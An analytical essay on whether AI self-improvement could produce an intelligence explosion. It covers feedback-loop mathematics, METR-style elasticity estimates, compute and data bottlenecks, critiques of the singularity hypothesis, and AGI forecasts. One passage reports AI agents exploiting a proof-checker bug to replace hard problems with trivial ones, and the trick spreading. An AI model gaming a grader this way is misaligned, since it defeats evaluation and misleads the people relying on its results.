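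Growth can be faster than exponential even with a minimum generation time, because later turns could achieve more than a doubling. Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and each monthly turn adds $A^2$. The values after each turn are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This sequence outpaces every exponential, yet $A$ is finite at every date. If the same rule applied continuously, $A$ would reach infinity after one month.

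Ord proves a general result about loops with separate turns. $A$ reaches infinity at a definite date only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the turns add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them.
2. $A$ eventually passes every finite level.

The first condition requires the generation time to shrink toward zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Suppose that each turn doubles $A$ and that the turns take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with turn $n$ taking $12/n$ months. These times shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. $A$ still grows faster than any exponential, because the number of completed doublings doubles roughly every eight months.

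The second condition is much easier to meet. Even adding 1 to $A$ each turn produces a singularity if the turns get shorter fast enough. Otherwise, no finite gain per turn can produce one.

Real loops differ in length. Ord estimates that it could take decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to design a better way of pretraining, and seconds to improve the software around a model. The fast loops can't replace the slow ones for long, because an agent that keeps rewriting that software will probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves. Eth and Davidson considered AI that repeatedly shortens its own training time, but they didn't suggest it could do so indefinitely.

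Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases. First, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between AI generations falls and growth accelerates. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, such as the best that its hardware or training data allow. That limit could be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

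*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delays with a different model. Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemiology, that an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In his model, an improvement amplifies itself if it produces more than one further improvement of the same size in the next development cycle. If each improvement produces 1.5 more and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. More researchers and chips can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so fast progress alone doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

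Burtsev's model also shows why measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose two similar laboratories make up the industry, and each improvement leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at the laboratory that made it and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but the industry would, because each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements across the two.

### What a short stretch of data can show

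AI capability, $A$, could outpace every exponential and still never reach infinity. This would happen if it grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month. Measurements over a limited period therefore cannot show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on what happens to the loop later. Ord accepts such measurements as limited evidence and suggests that laboratories report their generation times too.

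The choice of measure can create another false signal. A system's average time between failures goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes, but this only means its reliability has reached 100 per cent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's set perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

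For the claim that current systems are steps toward a singularity in the ordinary sense, rather than the mathematical one, a large and lasting speed-up could matter as much as whether $r$ is above 1. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord considers this dangerous even though the curve would keep the same shape.

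### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham, a METR researcher, and his colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They note that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, so they focus on self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing.

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. In the simplest version, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements by two routes. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. To get the strength of a route, multiply the elasticities along it. Then add the routes together:

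$$e_1+e_2\,e_3>1$$

- $e_1$ is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, without any help from AI.
- $e_2$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.
- $e_3$ is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new improvements.

If $e_1$ is 0.4, $e_2$ is 0.8 and $e_3$ is 0.5, the total is $0.4+0.8\times0.5=0.8$, so the acceleration fades. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and $e_3$ rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates by itself.

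This total plays the same role as $r$. In the earlier case where AI does all the research, the direct route contributes $1-\beta$ and the route through AI contributes $\lambda$, so the total is again $1+\lambda-\beta$. The new form also applies while people still do much of the research, as they do now.

The elasticities could change, so an acceleration that sustains itself today could stop doing so later. Cunningham and colleagues also describe slower loops through the economy, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips and data. These loops would add to the total, but the estimate below leaves them out.

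### The 15 per cent threshold

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and rearrange the formula:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research gain per index point}\times 6.5>1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. The index rises 6.5 points when training compute increases about 2.7-fold, and better algorithms are assumed to have the same effect as more compute.

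The research gain per point must therefore be more than $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent. Gaining one more index point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, that much progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if the more capable AI supplies at least that much extra effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent.

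Nobody has measured the actual gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate:

1. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all, so they count the gain as zero.
2. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher.
3. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
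4. A fourfold gain over 16 points is $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, or 9 per cent per point.

Since 9 is less than 15, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period. They expect the gain per point to rise, because AI has become much more useful for research with each generation. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

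### How far to trust the 9 per cent

The 9 per cent is too high for two reasons. First, the fourfold figure comes from the survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whose respondents probably overestimated their gain. METR's survey of technical workers found that AI made their output 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Second, research needs computing power as well as labour, so a given percentage increase in staff productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage.

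The 9 per cent could also understate the current gain per point, because it is an average over 16 index points, and the latest points added more than the early ones if AI's usefulness is rising. In October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, three times the spring figure. If the company's models improved by eight index points in between, in line with the long-run trend, their estimate rose by about 15 per cent per point, close to the threshold. If the models improved by 16 points, it rose by 7 per cent per point. METR considered the October poll very weak evidence, so it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, but an average dating back to early 2025 could miss a recent change.

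The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from well under threefold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only pretraining. The table shows how the threshold changes with these estimates.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
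|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, a 9 per cent gain would be enough. The last row is a hypothetical case in which research effort grows faster than they assume. That could well be happening, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

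The finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable but fragile best guess. Companies could allow a much better test by publishing how they divide their research spending and how fast their algorithms improve. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a newer model than others would be better still, because it would measure the gain per point directly.

### Acceleration in only some skills

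So far, capability has been a single number, but an AI system can be much better at some things than at others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide it in two. Narrow capability is whatever helps to improve AI algorithms, and broad capability is whatever helps with the rest of the economy. ("Narrow" here describes a group of skills, so a general system can have narrow capability too.)

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration involves only narrow capability. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, and use those algorithms to improve further, while its ability to run a business or manage a hospital improved much more slowly. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that software can check, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrower acceleration more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

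This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. A computer can test thousands of versions of a training program and keep the fastest, but each trial of a new way to run a hospital would take months, and people would disagree about the results.

AI may also be better at some parts of AI research than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that stage 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. This nearly doubles overall efficiency, but perfecting that stage would save only another $0.5 million. Progress then stalls until someone improves the other stage. A spurt can also end because a method is close to its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's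 theoretical capacity, further work can at most double its speed on that chip.

Rapid improvement on AI research benchmarks could therefore be the start of an intelligence explosion or a temporary spurt. One way to tell which is to check whether AI is also speeding up the parts of research where it used to be weak. Another is to check whether new models improve as quickly on work that software can't grade.

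A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. An AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Such a discovery would help with almost any job, including jobs with little training data.

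## Weighing the obstacles between current AI and a singularity

A loop that accelerates in an equation can still stall in practice for lack of ideas, computing power or data. Genewein and colleagues list seven such frictions. How much each one matters depends on how AI would get from AGI to superintelligence, and they describe four pathways that could operate at the same time:

- Scaling means more computing power, more data and larger models.
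- A paradigm shift would replace today's methods with something fundamentally different, such as a new kind of network or training.
- Collectives of AGI agents could divide up work and achieve more than any one agent, as companies do with people.
- Recursive improvement means that AI does more and more of AI research.

| Friction | Pathways it affects most | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Scaling | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that learn from less |
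| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Scaling | Revenue from AI, more efficient algorithms |
| Large neural networks are the wrong method | Scaling | A paradigm shift, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Paradigm shifts, recursive improvement | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Scaling, recursive improvement | Collectives, learning by interacting with the world |
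| Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly enough | Recursive improvement, collectives | Tests made by AI, open-ended scientific goals |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | All four | Competition between companies and between countries |

Genewein and colleagues don't link every friction to a pathway, so some of the middle column is inferred from the mechanisms they describe. A law or an international agreement could slow all four pathways, but the other frictions could slow progress even if everyone wanted to go faster.

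### Ideas that become harder to find

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Thorstad (2024) cites in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold. They made up for this with far more labour and capital. Drug research shows a similar decline. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

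Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to add than human ones. Training a person takes years, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, then after about 15 months the company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for roughly the original cost.

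But the chip figure probably understates the problem in AI. An 18-fold decline over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which means each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. On that assumption, 18 times as many researchers could keep up the pace for about four doublings, rather than 21.

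Adding AI researchers also helps only if they can work usefully in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. AI research has similar limits, since the later steps of a training run depend on the earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is harder if they are copies with the same biases.

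Trammell finds that the usual forecasts still hold if the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If the tools improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or growth settles at a faster but steady rate. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop adding anything. AI companies could run this experiment now, and it would be better evidence about AI research than any figure from the chip industry.

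### Experiments that extra researchers can't replace

Some research tasks may need people for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways in which AI can improve. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies of a system that lacks research judgement won't supply that judgement. By design, the model leaves out another limit, the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas.

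Whether this limit would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). A simple version of their formula is:

$$F=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $K$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is research labour and $F$ is total research effort, and all of them start at 1. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks toward zero as labour grows. Even with infinitely many AI researchers, total effort can't exceed $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$:

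| $\sigma$ | Maximum gain from extra labour alone |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | About 30-fold |
| 0.9 | About 500-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The 30-fold ceiling also appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. That ceiling would rule out a finite-time singularity, but research at 30 times the normal pace could still be far too fast for people to follow. A twofold ceiling looks too low if METR's figures for Anthropic are right, since they imply that AI has already raised the company's pace about 1.7-fold while people still direct the work.

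In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted heavily toward it. This shift gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power can largely replace each other.

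However, researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, and those experiments required more computing power as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

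The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs used only 10 per cent.

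AI researchers could get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If they could predict results reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the computing power for one full-size experiment could run a thousand small ones. But some improvements matter mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose gains are large when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small when it uses little.

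Forethought generally expects an intelligence explosion, but it concedes that the dependence of algorithmic progress on larger training runs could very plausibly block one. If algorithmic progress ran only half as fast without larger runs, the estimated return to research would also halve. A return of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI considers the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky.

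A company could learn much more by randomly giving some research teams extra labour, some extra computing power and some both, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. If labour alone helped almost as much as both, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. The labour could come from AI agents, which would make the trial cheaper. Until someone runs the trial, the shortage of computing power for experiments is probably the most serious known obstacle to a loop driven by software alone.

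### Chips, power and money

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

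Electricity supply is often cited as the limit that could stop this growth. By the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A grid expert told Fortune (2026) that the US electricity industry had "got out of practice" at building after 25 years of little growth in demand. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, is supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 but had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026. Epoch AI nevertheless argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, which so far supports this view.

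Money may become scarce sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to use savings or raise money from investors and lenders, who would want returns.

A shortage of chips would hurt scaling most. A loop driven by better software could in principle accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, if experiments didn't hold it back. We can test this by watching AI progress when growth in computing power slows. That growth has slowed since 2023 without a matching slowdown in capability gains, but at 2.5-fold a year it is still very fast, so this has been a weak test.

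### Data, and the problem of grading it

Developers train models largely on material that people wrote, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but training repeatedly on unfiltered model output can make a model worse. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of each game determined which side had won. Where no such check exists, better examples usually come from human experts, who can't demonstrate work far beyond their own ability.

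Above that level, AI would have to construct better examples itself, which Forethought expects to be slower. AI would also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax" on its own inventions. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human posts and programs, but no such material will exist for a method an AI system has just invented.

According to Forethought, these handicaps would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive generations would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If data problems make each step 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still a quarter shorter than the last. But the argument depends on the handicap staying constant, and nobody has measured whether it does. If data problems instead lengthened the three steps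 by factors of 1.5, 2 and 2.67, every step would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear.

The loop might also have trouble starting. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, such as designing experiments and coordinating parallel projects. Forethought accepts that this could delay the automation of AI research, since developers have plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement.

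Even unlimited data would be of little use if nobody could grade it. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents proved theorems for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A system trained on those results would have become better at exploiting the bug rather than at mathematics.

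The most informative sign would be rapid improvement at work with few human examples and no automatic grader. A model that could master a new research method from one paper would weaken the data objection even more.

### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Some critics think more data and computing power would not be enough because the method itself is wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that models trained to predict text can't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks AI must learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the effects of its actions. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules.

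The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the more sweeping versions of this view. If language models could only recombine familiar patterns, they should not have mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 or solved famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus has a partial defence, because many of the year's AI-generated proofs rely on Lean, a symbolic program that checks logical steps. The critics have a stronger case on lasting learning and everyday reliability, where models have improved much less.

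It is also unclear what would count as a new paradigm. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. They report relatively broad agreement that the current approach is insufficient for AGI, but they think developers may close the gap by adding components, such as a way to keep learning after release. If that worked, both LeCun's supporters and his opponents could say they had been right. The critics' claim would be easier to test if they named a task that no extension of today's models could do.

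Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, proposes a more specific limit called the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on a vast amount of text containing only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

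A real version of this test would be valuable, but there is far too little text from before Newton to train a frontier model. A more practical sign would be human researchers adopting the concepts an AI invents as well as the answers it gives. Mathematicians have taken a step in this direction by reusing the technique from the unit distance result. If AGI does need a new paradigm, AI that falls short of AGI could still help people find it, so this obstacle may delay progress rather than stop it.

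### The pace of the world outside the laboratory

Even very capable AI might change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new method has little effect until people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work. This took decades with electricity because factory owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. On this view, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave societies enough time to adapt.

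Physical processes also add delays. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI may propose a new biological mechanism at digital speed, but that does not make chemical reactions any faster. Better chips need new factories as well as better designs.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much faster effects. They think automated research would produce a burst of new technology, which would drive an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial expansion. They model research effort as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, and set the exponent on thinking at 0.7 because about 70 per cent of US research spending goes to labour. A thousandfold increase in thinking, with no extra laboratories or equipment, would then multiply research effort by $1{,}000^{0.7}$, or about 126.

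This reply is weaker than it looks, because the formula corresponds to a $\sigma$ of exactly 1 and so puts no ceiling on what extra thought can achieve. Sceptics believe there is a ceiling, and that a thousand times more thought about a drug won't replace the clinical trial. The 70 per cent figure also describes human research at today's scale, so it is weak evidence about research in which thought has grown a thousandfold relative to equipment.

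Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for hospitals and factories than for AI companies. An AI company can adopt a new model as soon as it has trained one, without waiting for outside customers to change. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly. To judge the wider effects, it would help to track how long each new capability takes to affect measures such as the number of useful drugs or the cost of building a factory.

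### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad combines several of these obstacles into a single argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

One argument against a singularity is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad adds that this difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so AI can't escape it. He is right, but the growth equations already include this difficulty, and in them progress can still accelerate if the supply of research effort grows quickly enough.

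Another obstacle is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. But a tenfold speedup in AI research would already be dramatic. A bottleneck may also be temporary, since AI researchers would have a strong reason to work on it.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Genewein and colleagues agree that frictions typically slow growth long before it approaches infinity, bending the curve into an S-shape. But unlike Thorstad, they think nobody knows where growth would level off, so it could happen soon or well above human ability.

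His most distinctive premise is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

The choice of scale partly explains this pattern. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR did so the following year with its time horizon. Task length is closer than a chess rating to what research requires, though it isn't the same as intelligence.

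Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that smarter systems are proportionately better designers. Chalmers supports it by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many generations of AI.

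All of this rests on the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, but it reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when it becomes infinite. Thorstad compares such curves with a 1960 model of population growth, which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

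Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the Singularity*, respond partly by defending a weak version of the singularity hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to support than the strong version but nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly produce safety-relevant changes quickly. This seems the right response to Thorstad. His premises make growth across many orders of magnitude look unlikely, but they give much less reason to doubt that AI research could run several times faster for a few years.

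## Using forecasts and expert opinion

Nobody can yet measure how long these obstacles will hold AI back, so many people look to forecasts. A forecast is good evidence if it names an event we can check later, relies on a trend or model that others can examine, and comes from a forecaster with a good record and little to gain from the answer. Hardly any AGI forecasts meet all these conditions, but some come much closer than others.

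### What is supposed to happen

The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with the prediction "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich gives no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction. This is unfortunate because Benaich does grade his own predictions, and scored his ten from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

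The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, is much more precise. In spring 2026, respondents forecast when a commercially available system would outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks. Running the system could cost at most five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 2050. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

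Even these dates are easy to misread because they are conditional. The experts first gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, they gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent, which is half of 80. It would reach 50 per cent between the two dates, at about 2057.

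LEAP also asks people to predict what other panellists will say, and these predictions can be misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. Someone could be sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say it did.

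### What the date rests on

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, using comparisons such as the capacity of the human brain. She then projected the growth of effective computing power to find when it would reach that level. Her estimate centred on the 2050s.

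A forecast like this is useful because critics can change one assumption and see how the date moves. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times as much effective computing power as today's best system. Reaching that would take 21 years if the supply triples every year, or ten years if it grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Even that is rather late, according to Astral Codex Ten.

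It also matters whether a forecast date is a mode or a median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The year in the title was their mode, meaning the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers took it as the date by which the forecasters expected AGI. If 2027 had a 15 per cent chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the mode even though AGI would probably come later.

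Some probabilities are not based on any model. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* criticises estimates of human extinction for this reason, but accepts that other AI forecasts can be valuable. The same criticism seems to apply to estimates of an intelligence explosion, since there has never been one from which to calculate a rate. A figure of 20 per cent may still be an honest summary of someone's judgement, but the reasons for it matter more than the figure itself.

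### Too fast in 1965, too slow in 2025

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction specified a clear event and date, but it was badly wrong, and he is now the standard example of overconfidence about AI. Computers of the time could prove some theorems and play board games, but these successes were weak evidence of how well machines would do most other work.

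A more recent example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, which didn't happen. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. He was wrong about the job and the demand for it, more than about whether AI could learn to read scans.

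Over the last 18 months, the usual mistake has been to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

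| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company, annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

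Todd, who was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the LEAP panel, did not expect a score of 97 per cent until 2030. Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June 2026 probably explains some of the later rise in scores, but models had passed his forecast for 2026 before the correction.

The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

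These misses are closer to one large surprise than to many small, independent ones. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which he considers a major reason his early forecasts were too slow. If progress slowed in 2027, the same forecasters could start to look too optimistic.

Todd's results also mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, found that only one of the five it had settled by September came true, a forecast about a mathematics competition. Three of the four failures were about work: Hinton's forecast, a claim that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, and a claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are far too few to give a reliable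 success rate, but the pattern fits Todd's finding that forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment have been right so far. People seem to underestimate what AI will be able to do, while expecting it to change jobs sooner than it does.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, published the newest large survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

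The survey's respondents estimate when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table adds earlier figures from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

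| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

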